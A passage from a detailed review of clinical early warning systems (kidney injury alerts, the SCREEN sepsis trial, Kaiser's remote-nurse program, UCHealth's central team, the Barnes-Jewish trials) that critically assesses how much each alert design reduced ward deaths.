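Duke's automatic NEWS warning, which Bedoya evaluated in 2019, failed by the clinicians' standard because it exhausted the ward nurses without improving outcomes. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* reports that neither systematic reviews nor randomized trials have found a clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores. The paper argues that a score must add to what is already clinically evident and lead to useful action. An automatic NEWS alert often does not meet the first requirement, because the nurse who receives it may have just entered the abnormal readings.

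A creatinine result is easier to overlook than a fast pulse, so clinicians had a better chance of learning something new from the kidney injury alert. It changed what they did, but only slightly. Within 24 hours, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for a fluid drip, compared with 34.8% in the control group. Urine tests were also more common in the alert group, at 17.0% compared with 14.9%. By the end of the stay, clinicians had put kidney injury on the problem list of 70% of the alert group and 63% of the control group. They asked for a kidney specialist equally often in both groups.

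Patients did no better with the alerts. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the control group had died, started dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.13, so a relative reduction in these outcomes of more than about 7% is unlikely. The death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

The overall figure combined very different results from non-teaching and teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the control group (8.6%). That is about 26 more deaths than expected at the control group's rate. At the four teaching hospitals, the alert group had a slightly lower death rate than the control group (about 7.9% against 9.0%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

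Wilson and colleagues first suspected that the extra fluids had overloaded patients' circulation, but accounting for fluids, breathing rate and oxygen saturation did not explain the deaths. Drugs, specialist consultations and the type of clinician who saw the alert did not explain them either. The number of other alerts also made no difference to the result, which is evidence against fatigue as a simple explanation. The researchers could not test the remaining possibilities. The pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more urgent work or pushed them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued. The larger teaching hospitals may also have had safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that caught the resulting mistakes.

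Chance could also explain the difference between the two kinds of hospital, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, and the control group's death rate of 8.6% matches the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier. Adjusting for differences between the patients only reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. However, the researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals and chose the split between teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. Deaths were exactly equal overall, so either the alert killed patients in two hospitals while perhaps helping in the other four, or it had no effect and the deaths were unevenly distributed by chance. The researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis. Even so, the ethics boards had waived patients' consent on the assumption that a purely informative message carries minimal risk, and the finding is enough to discredit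 that assumption.

Later studies of kidney alerts suggest a small effect on care and little effect on survival. The meta-analysis *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* concludes that the alerts probably do not reduce mortality by as much as 10% and links them to more dialysis. Results differ considerably by study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of the ten earlier non-randomized studies found better patient outcomes, while the three earlier randomized trials suggested less benefit and occasional harm.

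More specific alerts may work better. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports another randomized trial, presented by Wilson, with more than 5,000 participants, all of whom had kidney injury and were taking a drug that could make it worse. The alerts led clinicians to stop more of these drugs, and one subgroup had better outcomes. A physician can decide within seconds to stop a named drug, but can't decide as quickly how to respond to an alert that only identifies kidney injury.

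### SCREEN and its lower mortality

SCREEN tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used qSOFA, a three-item score that nurses can work out in their heads. A patient gets one point each for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, 22 or more breaths a minute, and any reduction in consciousness. Two points within 12 hours set off the alert. The woman on the surgical ward, with a NEWS2 score of 6, would not have triggered it. She gets one point for her breathing rate, but her systolic pressure is 108 and she is fully alert.

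Besides the pop-up to the physician, the bedside nurse got one with a request to notify the medical team and record that a physician had received the message. The ward's charge nurse got a sound and a notice on a handheld device. Managers had a dashboard showing the number of alerts on each ward, the share that nurses and physicians had answered, and how long they had taken. The project team sent reports every two weeks and held frequent meetings about how to improve. Arabi and colleagues also describe training for ward staff before each group of wards started, monthly webinars, and a sepsis awareness campaign in all five hospitals. The campaign also covered the control wards, so it can't by itself explain a difference between the groups.

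The trial began in October 2019 with every alert silent. Five more wards then switched to visible alerts at each step, in random order. It took in 60,055 patients, 29,442 on wards with visible alerts and 30,613 on wards without. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, gives these results from the 2025 report in *JAMA*:

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
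|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

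Transfers to intensive care, rapid response calls and mechanical ventilation did not differ clearly after adjustment.

In the first row, the two groups died at almost the same rate, yet the alerts appear to have cut mortality by 15%. In a stepped-wedge trial, most control patients come early and most alert patients come late, and in this one the COVID-19 pandemic arrived in between. Patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely to have COVID-19 on admission (about 12%, compared with 5% of the others) and to have weakened immune systems. The statistical model therefore estimates that about 3.7% of the alert patients would have died without the alerts. In fact, 3.2% died, a difference equivalent to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

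This kind of adjustment is standard for the design, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* had already specified a modeled comparison, so the researchers did not add it in response to a null result. But the conclusion depends on how well the model accounted for the pandemic. Some wards became intensive care units during the surges, and the researchers had to drop those periods from the analysis.

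Crude mortality in the trial was 0.1 percentage points higher with screening, so the crude rates show no benefit. A physician's essay in Sensible Medicine, *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, wrongly describes the difference as a minuscule benefit of one death prevented per 1,000 patients. Its stronger objection is that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. A patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 20 counted as a survivor.

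The size of the effect is also hard to explain by the changes in treatment. One death prevented per 206 patients comes to about 143 deaths prevented on the wards with visible alerts. Among the 4,299 patients there who triggered an alert, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those who triggered a silent alert, a difference of roughly 330 patients. Tests for lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, were also more common (14.2% compared with 10.3%), but antibiotic orders within 12 hours were not significantly more common. If the alerts prevented 143 deaths, they did so mostly through changes that these counts do not capture, such as earlier visits from physicians or nurses.

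*Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary of the trial, notes that mortality fell in patients with and without a documented infection and suggests that better communication between nurses and physicians may have helped. An alert that prompts a nurse to call a physician about a patient with low blood pressure could help whether the cause is sepsis or bleeding. However, the same pattern would appear if mortality was already falling for unrelated reasons and the model did not fully adjust for the decline.

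The estimates of harm and benefit come from similar models, so a reader who accepts the 15% fall in deaths has similar reason to take seriously the 20% higher odds of starting dialysis. Nobody has a good explanation for the increase in dialysis, but more antibiotics could account for the *C. difficile* infections, which often follow antibiotic treatment. On active wards, 81% of alerted patients got new antibiotics at some point during their stay, compared with 72% in the control group. The rise in arrest calls may not reflect more cardiac arrests, because staff who are worried about a patient can call the team earlier.

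### Faster antibiotics in two emergency departments

Two smaller trials tested machine-learning alerts in emergency departments, where sepsis patients arrive untreated and it is easier to start treatment an hour sooner. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, used Epic's sepsis model from August to December 2019. The analysis covered 598 patients. Clinicians saw the alert for 285 of them, and the software recorded it without displaying it for the other 313. Taj and colleagues report that the visible alert came with an automatic notification to a pharmacist.

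Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the control group. Over the next 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. In Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, the principal investigator, Yasir Tarabichi, said the pharmacists appreciated the system most because it made them feel more connected to the physicians' decisions. The trial tested both notifications together, so it can't show how much of the 42-minute difference came from the pharmacists. They may well have helped, since alerting the people who supply the drug removes one handover.

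This result surprised people who had read a University of Michigan study of the same model. On past records there, the model would have missed a significant number of sepsis patients while generating many alerts. Tarabichi replied that the Michigan study had evaluated the model alone, whereas his team had tested whether physicians do better with it. Both findings can be true, because a model that misses many cases may still speed up treatment in those it catches. But the MetroHealth analysis covered only patients who had sepsis, so it does not count the time clinicians spent on false alarms for other patients.

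The second trial, in a single emergency department in Thailand, randomized whole shifts, so every patient who arrived during a shift got the same kind of care. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, report that 68% of patients got antibiotics within an hour of triage with the alert, compared with 60% without it. Antibiotic timing is a process measure, and neither this trial nor MetroHealth's had mortality as its primary endpoint.

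It is unclear whether machine-learning alerts reduce sepsis deaths more than simple rules do. SCREEN, the largest of the trials discussed here, lowered mortality with a three-item rule. In *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis of 36 studies of sepsis alerts, machine-learning systems were associated with 44% lower mortality and simple rules with 27%, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely and the two groups of studies differed in their patients and hospitals. Only 6 of the 36 studies were randomized trials, and the statistical method used the results of the other 30 as its starting point. Because randomized and non-randomized studies of kidney alerts had such different results, the reductions in the meta-analysis are probably overestimates.

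### Why some alerts worked

Training is an unlikely explanation on its own. The Yale clinicians also had sessions about the alert before it started, and their patients did no better. Those sessions covered the definition of kidney injury and the ethics of the study but deliberately included no treatment advice, whereas SCREEN's training stressed timely treatment and continued throughout the trial. The Minnesota lessons came through the alert itself, and almost nobody saw them. Training may help if it happens away from the pop-up and covers what to do when one appears.

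Requiring staff to respond looks more promising. The kidney alert prompted clinicians to agree or disagree, but nobody followed up. In SCREEN, the nurse had to call a physician, the physician had to record a judgment, and managers could see which wards were slow. Nurses acknowledged alerts for about 73% of alerted patients. But the Thai and MetroHealth alerts also sped up treatment, and their published summaries don't mention similar supervision. Requiring a response may matter more on wards, where staff aren't expecting a new diagnosis, than in emergency departments, where they routinely make them.

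The alerts also went to different staff. Wilson and colleagues list excluding nurses and pharmacists as a limitation of their trial, whereas SCREEN included nurses and MetroHealth included pharmacists. SCREEN and MetroHealth also both dealt with a condition that has a standard first treatment. Kidney injury has many causes and no single treatment for all of them, so even a prompt, careful response to the alert might not have helped the patient. This difference between conditions probably explains the difference in results at least as much as anything about the pop-ups does.

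The effect of baseline care is harder to judge, because none of these trials varied it or measured it in a comparable way. In principle, an alert should help most where staff are slow to recognize sepsis. But Tarabichi said that most patients at MetroHealth were already getting antibiotics fairly quickly, and 60% of the Thai control group met a strict one-hour target. The kidney trial suggests that a hospital's ordinary care can also protect against hasty responses to an alert.

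Chance and statistical modeling could account for part of the contrast. The kidney trial does not rule out a small benefit, and the fall in deaths in SCREEN would be smaller if its model overcorrected for the pandemic. Arabi and colleagues tested the pop-up together with calls to physicians, dashboards and fortnightly reports, so SCREEN does not show whether the pop-up would work alone.

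## Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

SCREEN showed its alert to bedside nurses, charge nurses, physicians and managers. Kaiser Permanente Northern California's Advance Alert Monitor instead removed the score from ward staff's screens and had remote nurses monitor it. The program is the best-known example of nurse-mediated review, in which a nurse assesses a flagged patient before anyone contacts a physician. In a large study published in 2020, Kaiser's researchers linked the program to a 16% lower risk of death among flagged patients. However, they did not randomize patients, and participating hospitals received considerably more than the score and remote nurses.

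### The two-hospital pilot

AHRQ reports that only 3–4% of Kaiser's admissions involved a transfer to intensive care after the patient deteriorated on the ward, yet those patients accounted for as many as a quarter of hospital deaths. In November 2013, Kaiser began testing the score at its hospitals in South San Francisco and Sacramento.

Dummett, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice*, report that the project team first had to persuade colleagues that there was a problem. The team reviewed patients' charts from 2011 and 2012, which made it hard for colleagues to deny that unexpected deterioration happened at their own hospital. For two weeks before the launch, programmers phoned selected physician leaders whenever a patient crossed the threshold, to show them what kind of patient the system would identify. The team also changed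 the project's name, Early Detection of Impending Physiologic Deterioration, after discussions with public relations staff raised the concern that it could frighten patients.

Once live, the system put three scores on clinicians' dashboards every six hours. One measured how unstable the patient had been over the previous three days, and another measured chronic illness over the previous year. The third combined these with other data to estimate the risk of deterioration within 12 hours. If that risk reached 8%, a rapid response nurse took fresh vital signs, assessed the patient and told the physician, the bedside nurse and a social worker. The hospitalist then reviewed the chart, saw the patient and wrote a plan. Because the alert was meant to give 12 hours' warning, staff dealt with cardiac arrests and ordinary rapid response calls first.

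The clinicians had agreed to the 8% threshold in advance and accepted that they would evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each true case. That is about twice the workload per true case estimated above from Kaiser's later figures. Those figures included deterioration at any point in the stay, whereas the pilot's may include only deterioration within 12 hours of a score.

The two pilot hospitals updated their scores every six hours, a long time for a patient who is getting worse. One updated them at 4 and 10, a.m. and p.m., and the other at 2 and 8. The woman on the surgical ward had her fever and fast pulse at 2 a.m. The first hospital would have included those readings in its 4 a.m. score, but if her nurse had entered them a few minutes after 2 at the second, they would not have affected her score until 8 a.m.

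The pilot also exposed gaps in responsibility unrelated to the model. Soon after the launch, a patient who had just left intensive care triggered an alert, and the team realized that no protocol specified whether the intensivist or the hospitalist should respond. The pilot hospitals eventually made the hospitalists responsible for the whole process. When Kaiser planned the wider rollout, it let each hospital decide who would be responsible for alerts about surgical patients.

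Writing up the response caused more trouble. The first template was a checklist of every organ system, and physicians who already knew the patient found it redundant and annoying. After more than 30 revisions, it covered only the main risk of deterioration and the plan to reduce it. Even then, staff felt little urgency about documenting something that might happen in the next 12 hours.

Some clinicians started treating patients whose scores were still rising toward 8%, and the response team would arrive to hear that things were already under control. Dummett and colleagues call this "chasing the alert". This may well have helped patients, and Kaiser gave up that benefit when it hid the scores. Nobody suggested ending the pilot, although the team had no resources for a formal survey of clinicians.

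### What happens after an alert

For the other 19 hospitals, Kaiser took the scores off clinicians' dashboards to limit alert fatigue. Paulson and colleagues describe the Virtual Quality Team that took over, whose registered nurses monitor alerts around the clock. Scores now came every hour instead of every six hours.

Suppose the surgical patient's risk reaches 8% at three in the morning. The alert goes to a remote nurse instead of her own nurse. The remote nurse reads her chart, including the operation two days earlier and the new fever, then calls the rapid response nurse at her hospital to discuss the case. Accounts differ on whether the remote nurse can decide not to call. Paulson and colleagues describe a call after each chart review, whereas AHRQ describes a call only if the chart confirms signs of deterioration.

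The rapid response nurse does a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician. The physician can start what Kaiser calls clinical rescue, which may include moving the patient to intensive care before she gets worse. The physician can also request an urgent palliative care consultation, in addition to rescue or instead of it. Palliative care specialists focus on comfort and on what the patient wants from treatment. For a frail patient with advanced cancer, an alert may therefore lead to a decision against intensive care.

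The three-hour limit covers all of this, including documenting the assessment and any intervention in the patient's record under a standard phrase. The remote nurse checks the record to confirm that this was done and continues to follow the patient. AHRQ reports that compliance has consistently been above 90%.

That figure means the nurses nearly always wrote the note in time, but it doesn't measure what treatment the patients got or whether it was the right one. If the alert comes only two hours before a patient collapses, a nurse who meets the deadline may arrive too late, so bedside nurses still need their ordinary right to call for help.

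### Fewer deaths among flagged patients

The 19 hospitals joined the program one or a few at a time between August 2016 and January 2019. Kaiser's researchers used past records to calculate the same score for every patient since August 2015. This let them compare patients whose alerts brought a response with patients who would have triggered an alert if their hospital had already joined.

Of the 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold, 15,487 occurred when the program was running at the hospital and 28,462 when it was not. The main analysis left out the two pilot hospitals, whose protocol had been different, and each of the other 19 hospitals contributed patients to both groups. AHRQ wrongly describes the pilot hospitals as the intervention group and all the others as the comparison group.

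Of the patients in the program, 15.8% died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% of those outside it. The death rate was lower after the launch in all 19 hospitals, though the last one to join had only 71 flagged stays by the end of the study. The program's patients also went to intensive care less often (17.7% compared with 20.9%), and those who survived went home after an average of 6.5 days instead of 7.2.

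The researchers then adjusted for age, diagnosis, severity of illness, differences between hospitals and changes over time, among other things. They ran the same analysis on patients who never reached the threshold, in case the attention given to flagged patients came at the expense of others. A ratio below 1 means that the outcome was less common with the program:

| Outcome | Flagged patients (95% interval) | Other ward patients (95% interval) |
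|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Intensive care within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |
| Alive, at home and not readmitted at 30 days | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) |
| Rate of discharge from hospital | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

The 30-day period starts at the alert for flagged patients and at admission for the others. Patients without alerts left the hospital very slightly later when the program was running, but they were no more likely to die.

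In the study, the estimated difference in mortality among flagged patients was 3.8 percentage points, or about 26 flagged patients for each death avoided. The study's range of uncertainty corresponds to about 17 to 67 patients. Even 26 may be optimistic, because applying a relative risk of 0.84 directly to the two groups' death rates gives a difference of only 3.0 to 3.3 points, or 30 to 33 patients per death avoided. By the standards of hospital care, any of these numbers would be very good for a chart review and a visit from a nurse.

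The study also gives an annual total of 520 deaths avoided, which seems inconsistent with its other numbers. It estimates 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible stays, or about 460 a year at 153,000 eligible stays. Both totals are for a year with the program running in all 19 hospitals, not for the study period, when most flagged patients were in hospitals that had not yet started the program.

Kaiser's result has two advantages over SCREEN's. It includes deaths after discharge, so sending dying patients home or to a hospice could not explain it. It also appears in the raw death rates, which differed by 23% in relative terms. Adjustment reduced the difference to 16%.

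### Other explanations

The hospitals mostly did not join in random order. The three with the most expected deaths and transfers went first, in a random sequence, and the other 16 followed in an order based on geography and on where the few implementation teams could go next. This order would exaggerate the program's effect if managers tended to launch it where staff were ready and those hospitals were already improving faster than the rest. Fixed differences between hospitals would matter little because the analysis compares each hospital with itself, and the model includes a time trend to account for steady improvement across the region.

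Some of the changes that came with the launch were part of the program itself. Hospitals got dedicated rapid response nurses, training, standard procedures and an oversight committee. Kaiser also considered access to palliative care seven days a week a key part of the strategy. An experienced critical care nurse who is free to walk the wards might save lives even without a risk score.

Palliative care is a less likely explanation for the fall in 30-day mortality. Flagged patients in the program were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, and conversations about their wishes could explain some of the fall in intensive care admissions. But patients who decide against intensive care don't usually live longer because of that decision.

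The study may make the program look slightly better than it was, because the researchers counted patients as alive if their outcome was missing or their follow-up was cut short. If follow-up ended with the study in February 2019, patients flagged in the last month had less than 30 days in which a death would count, and by then every hospital had the program. Roughly 1,000 patients would be affected, which could lower the program's death rate by at most half a percentage point, too little to explain the result.

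The researchers could not show how the alerts might have saved lives. Staff would presumably have done something different for the patients, but the researchers found no clinically significant differences and no consistent pattern in vital sign checks, treatments or changes in patients' care directives. They also could not establish exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a broad change in the hospitals' culture as the cause of the lower mortality.

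Averages could hide a benefit from the alerts, because deteriorating patients need different treatments. If one patient gets fluids because of an alert and another has them stopped, overall fluid use stays the same even though both patients benefit. The study can't distinguish this from a program in which the alerts changed nothing important.

Mortality barely changed among patients without alerts. A general improvement in care should have helped them too, so this suggests an effect specific to flagged patients. But patients without alerts also went to intensive care about 6% less often, so something other than the alerts probably affected care. The rapid response nurses' rounds of other high-risk patients might explain the decrease, as might a change in the hospitals unrelated to the program.

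The researchers defend their findings on the grounds that the study was large, that it adjusted for severity of illness using hourly data, and that every additional analysis found an effect in the same direction. They acknowledge that it was less rigorous than the much smaller randomized trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, where alerts to a rapid response team shortened stays but did not reduce deaths. They could not randomize individual patients because they had neither the technology nor the organization's permission.

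The researchers are also cautious about whether others could copy the program. Kaiser could share the cost among its hospitals, and its patients had insurance and belonged to a highly integrated system. The researchers add that remote monitoring is not the only way to get staff to respond without exhausting them.

The package as a whole probably reduced deaths at Kaiser. The fall was large, appeared in every hospital and was concentrated among the patients the program was for. The study provides almost no evidence of how much the remote nurses contributed, because no Kaiser hospital in the main analysis had the rest of the package without them.

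### A Wisconsin hospital where bedside nurses got the calls

An academic hospital in Wisconsin introduced a similar arrangement in 2018, except that its remote nurses called the patient's own nurse. A year later, 227 of these bedside nurses discussed the system in 28 focus groups, and Braun and colleagues reported their responses in *Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events* (2022).

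Patient Safety Solutions' *Challenges with Early Warning Systems* (2022) describes a commercial algorithm that combined 26 items from the record, including vital signs, laboratory values and nursing assessments. Twenty critical care nurses watched its alerts around the clock from a central site. When an alert came up, a nurse briefly reviewed the record and phoned the ward. At first the nurses had to call about every alert, but the hospital later let them skip those they judged false.

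Bedside nurses complained mainly that the remote nurses told them what they already knew. Bedside nurses typically entered their readings half an hour to two and a half hours after taking them. The algorithm could not react until then, and the remote nurse needed more time to read the chart and get someone on the phone. By the time the call came, the bedside nurse had often started or even finished treatment, and the call interrupted that work.

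They also considered most alerts false and complained that the system missed patients who were getting worse. Many blamed the false alerts on the nursing assessments in the score, which vary from one nurse to another. Even when an alert seemed right, they were often unsure what to do next. Some took the program as a slight on their ability to recognize a sick patient, and many thought the hospital should have spent the money on more staff. Yet many appreciated the remote nurses and sometimes called them for advice.

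These are opinions, and the study did not measure whether patients had better outcomes. Nurses may overestimate how often they had spotted a problem before the call. An alert can also look false because somebody treated the patient in time. Still, the complaint about late charting is hard to dismiss. As with automatic NEWS alerts, the nurse already knew the readings, so the algorithm could help only by combining them with other data or detecting a pattern the nurse had missed.

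The number of calls probably made things worse. The busiest wards in the study each had more than 100 alerts a month, or over three a day, while an entire Kaiser hospital averages two a day. Kaiser's calls also go to a rapid response nurse who has no patients to leave, a set procedure to follow, and a physician to consult. The Wisconsin hospital added a remote nurse but left the next decision with the person who was already busiest. Patient Safety Solutions makes a similar contrast with Kaiser, stressing its lower alert rate and the 12-hour warning that makes an immediate response unnecessary.

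### UCHealth's move to a central team

UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, first tried alerting bedside staff. The Colorado Sun (2023) reports that a three-month pilot of sepsis prediction did not detect more cases of sepsis or detect them earlier. Doctors and nurses said they were busy with patients who were already sick and had trouble thinking about who might get sick in 12 hours. Some nurses were so busy that they wrote vital signs on their arms and entered them at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of late alerts.

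UCHealth did not want to make the model less sensitive, so it sent the alerts to intensive care nurses at a center in Aurora instead. Each nurse watches up to 500 patients, with access to their charts and room cameras. The nurse decides whether an alert needs action, and can contact the bedside staff or send a response team. Another report in The Colorado Sun says UCHealth silenced most alarms on the wards and left them to the Aurora staff, who also checked that hospitals completed every step of sepsis treatment.

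According to UCHealth (2024), the center's remote nurses used to discuss a worrying patient with the ward before anything else happened. Since about 2023, they have been able to call the hospital's rapid response team directly if warning signs recur within 60 minutes. In the following months, the teams went out 25% more often, and transfers to a higher level of care fell by 8%. The center also leaves a camera on for six hours after a response to catch patients who improve briefly and then get worse.

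The center now plays a substantial part in UCHealth's emergency care. UCHealth's *Creating space and time for the art of nursing* (2026) reports that in the 2026 fiscal year the center's remote intensive care nurses called the rapid response team 4,500 times, 27% of all such calls, and that the center called 95.4% of sepsis alerts for inpatients. People in the hospitals still made the other 73% of rapid response calls.

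Its effect on deaths is much less certain. In 2023, UCHealth estimated that its sepsis system saved 375 lives a year and that its tools for other kinds of deterioration saved more than 800. By September 2025, UCHealth (2025) claimed at least 1,000 fewer sepsis deaths a year than it would have had with average mortality. A hospital can beat the average for many reasons, such as having healthier patients or recording milder cases as sepsis, so the second figure doesn't measure what the center achieved. Healthcare IT News' *UCHealth slashes code blues up to 70% with telehealth technologies* reports early drops of 25% to 70%, depending on the hospital, in emergency calls for cardiac arrest and similar crises on the wards. These are before-and-after comparisons by the organization that built the program, without a control group.

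The failed pilot is more informative because UCHealth had no reason to advertise it. It suggests that sending predictions to overloaded bedside staff can achieve nothing, as happened at Duke. It does not prove that the move to Aurora fixed the problem, because UCHealth also added cameras, treatment checklists and direct calls to response teams.

Few hospitals could build a center like UCHealth's alone. *How UCHealth monitors 22K hospital beds with AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that about 450 employees are based there, though they also handle work unrelated to deterioration, such as home monitoring. Sutter Health in California and the Guthrie Clinic in Pennsylvania have asked UCHealth for advice on building their own.

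### Similar results without the remote nurse

Remote monitoring can also use a sensor on the patient, so there is no wait for a nurse to record the readings. *Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation* (2025) evaluated a wearable device that continuously measures vital signs, together with changes to how the hospital's emergency response team worked. The study compared 656 patients from before these changes with 464 from after them. Deaths in hospital fell from 11.5% to 7.8%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.084).

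The study included only patients whom the emergency team visited and who then went to intensive care. Patients in the later group were less severely ill when they arrived there. Earlier detection would have this effect, but so would sending patients to intensive care who would previously have recovered on the ward. In the second case, the death rate among transferred patients would fall even if the device prevented no deaths.

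In a larger study, RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital system, set up the Epic Deterioration Index to notify rapid response teams automatically, without a remote nurse, when a patient reached the highest risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the change, and the adjusted odds of dying in hospital fell by 18%. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

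The drop of 4.5 percentage points is almost the same as Kaiser's unadjusted 4.6, although the New Jersey study counted only deaths in hospital. If both results are real, a hospital may be able to get much of the benefit by alerting a rapid response team directly, without paying for remote nurses. But the New Jersey study was another before-and-after comparison, and the hospitals also trained their staff and added alerts to the patient record. Remote nurses could still be worth having where alerts are frequent or the response team is small, since every false alert they screen out saves a trip to the bedside.

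## Scores sent to rapid response and rounding nurses

The New Jersey hospitals send their alerts straight to the rapid response team, where a nurse with no regular patients receives them. If the woman on the surgical ward crossed the threshold at three in the morning, this nurse would read her chart, walk to the ward, repeat her vital signs and ask the woman's regular nurse what had changed. The rapid response nurse would then decide whether to keep her on the ward with closer monitoring, phone the surgical resident or call the full team. A rounding nurse does similar work with less urgency, keeping a list of worrying patients and visiting them during the shift.

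Sending scores to rapid response or rounding nurses puts a trained person at the bedside before a physician hears about the score. Randomized trials of this and similar approaches have found little benefit. The favorable results come from nonrandomized studies.

### Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital

Barnes-Jewish, a 1,250-bed teaching hospital, tested sending the same score to two recipients. In 2011, Bailey, Chen and colleagues sent it to charge nurses (*A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration*, 2013). They paired eight medical wards by how often their patients had triggered alerts in the past, then randomly chose one ward from each pair to receive the pages. For the other four wards, the software stored the alerts without sending them.

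The score came from logistic regression, a formula that gives each measurement a fixed weight. It used 36 kinds of data from the previous 24 hours to estimate the chance of a transfer to intensive care. The researchers set the threshold so that each ward would get one or two alerts a day. They sent the alerts to charge nurses because few physicians were around in the evening. The charge nurse had to assess the patient and then phone the responsible physician, or call the rapid response team if the patient already looked much worse.

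Two years later, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts*, sent the alerts to the rapid response nurse's mobile phone. The hospital had freed this nurse from other clinical duties in 2012, and the trial required a response within 20 minutes. The nurse, a resident and a respiratory therapist considered what the patient wanted from treatment, which drugs and tests were missing, and whether the patient needed immediate support such as oxygen or fluids. This time the software randomized individual patients as they triggered an alert, 286 to a visible alert and 285 to a hidden one.

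| Outcome in alerted patients | Charge nurse paged | Silent | Rapid response nurse paged | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Death in hospital | 10.6% | 10.1% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Median stay | 7.1 days | 6.9 days | 4.5 days | 5.3 days |

Only the shorter hospital stay in the second trial was statistically significant (p = 0.038). Kollef and colleagues think the alerts probably contributed to it. But they also compared six other outcomes, so chance is a reasonable explanation, although Kaiser's flagged patients went home slightly sooner too.

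The second trial was too small to detect a realistic effect on deaths. The researchers had chosen its size to detect a fall in transfers from 20% to 12%, which would have been a very large effect. There were 21 deaths in one group and 22 in the other, and the 95% interval for the effect on the odds of death runs from about a halving to an increase of about three quarters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% reduction in mortality, like the one at Kaiser, a trial would need about 13,600 alerted patients at this death rate, 24 times as many as this trial had.

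The 2011 trial is harder to dismiss because it had 2,353 alerted patients. Its death counts give a relative risk of about 1.05, with an interval of roughly 0.83 to 1.34. Patients on the same ward tend to resemble one another, and accounting for that would widen the interval. Kaiser's 0.84 is barely inside the calculated interval, so the trial makes a benefit of that size unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

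The alerts in both trials were also less accurate than the researchers expected. In tests on past records, the score had wrongly flagged 2.4% of the patients who stayed out of intensive care, but on the wards in 2011 it flagged 10.4% of such patients. The rate probably rose because the researchers had trained and tested the formula on one 24-hour window per patient, whereas the live software recalculated the score whenever new data arrived, giving each patient many chances to cross the threshold. For the second trial, Kollef and colleagues expected 75 alerted patients per 1,000, of whom 30 would need intensive care. Instead, 121 per 1,000 triggered an alert, and 18% of those with hidden alerts were later transferred to intensive care. The nurse therefore had to see five or six patients for each transfer, rather than the expected two or three.

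Within 24 hours of the alert, the rapid response nurse had phoned the treating physician for 29% of patients in the alert group, compared with 20% in the control group, where ward nurses could still call the team themselves. More patients in the alert group had continuous oxygen monitoring (7% compared with 2%), but fewer got new antibiotics (32% compared with 43%). The researchers couldn't explain the difference in antibiotics, but they had compared 17 aspects of care, so one or two odd results are to be expected.

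The timing may also have been wrong. Half of the transfers came more than 27 hours after the alert. A nurse who arrives within 20 minutes may find a patient who looks well, and a second visit the next morning might do more good than a fast first one.

Bailey and colleagues suggested that their own alerts failed because they relied on nurses to phone physicians and were not tied to a specific treatment. Sending the alert to a team that included a resident removed the reliance on phone calls, but the team still had to work out what each patient needed. Kollef and colleagues point out that the ordinary rapid response service had also improved. Ward staff on the eight units called the team 121 times in 2009 and 415 times in 2012, which left fewer neglected patients for the alerts to find. The commentary *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts* concludes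 that the alerts added nothing to that service and diverted time and resources from it. That is a fair reading of the results for this score in this hospital, but the trial had too few deaths to settle the question for other scores.

### Accurate but late at Stanford

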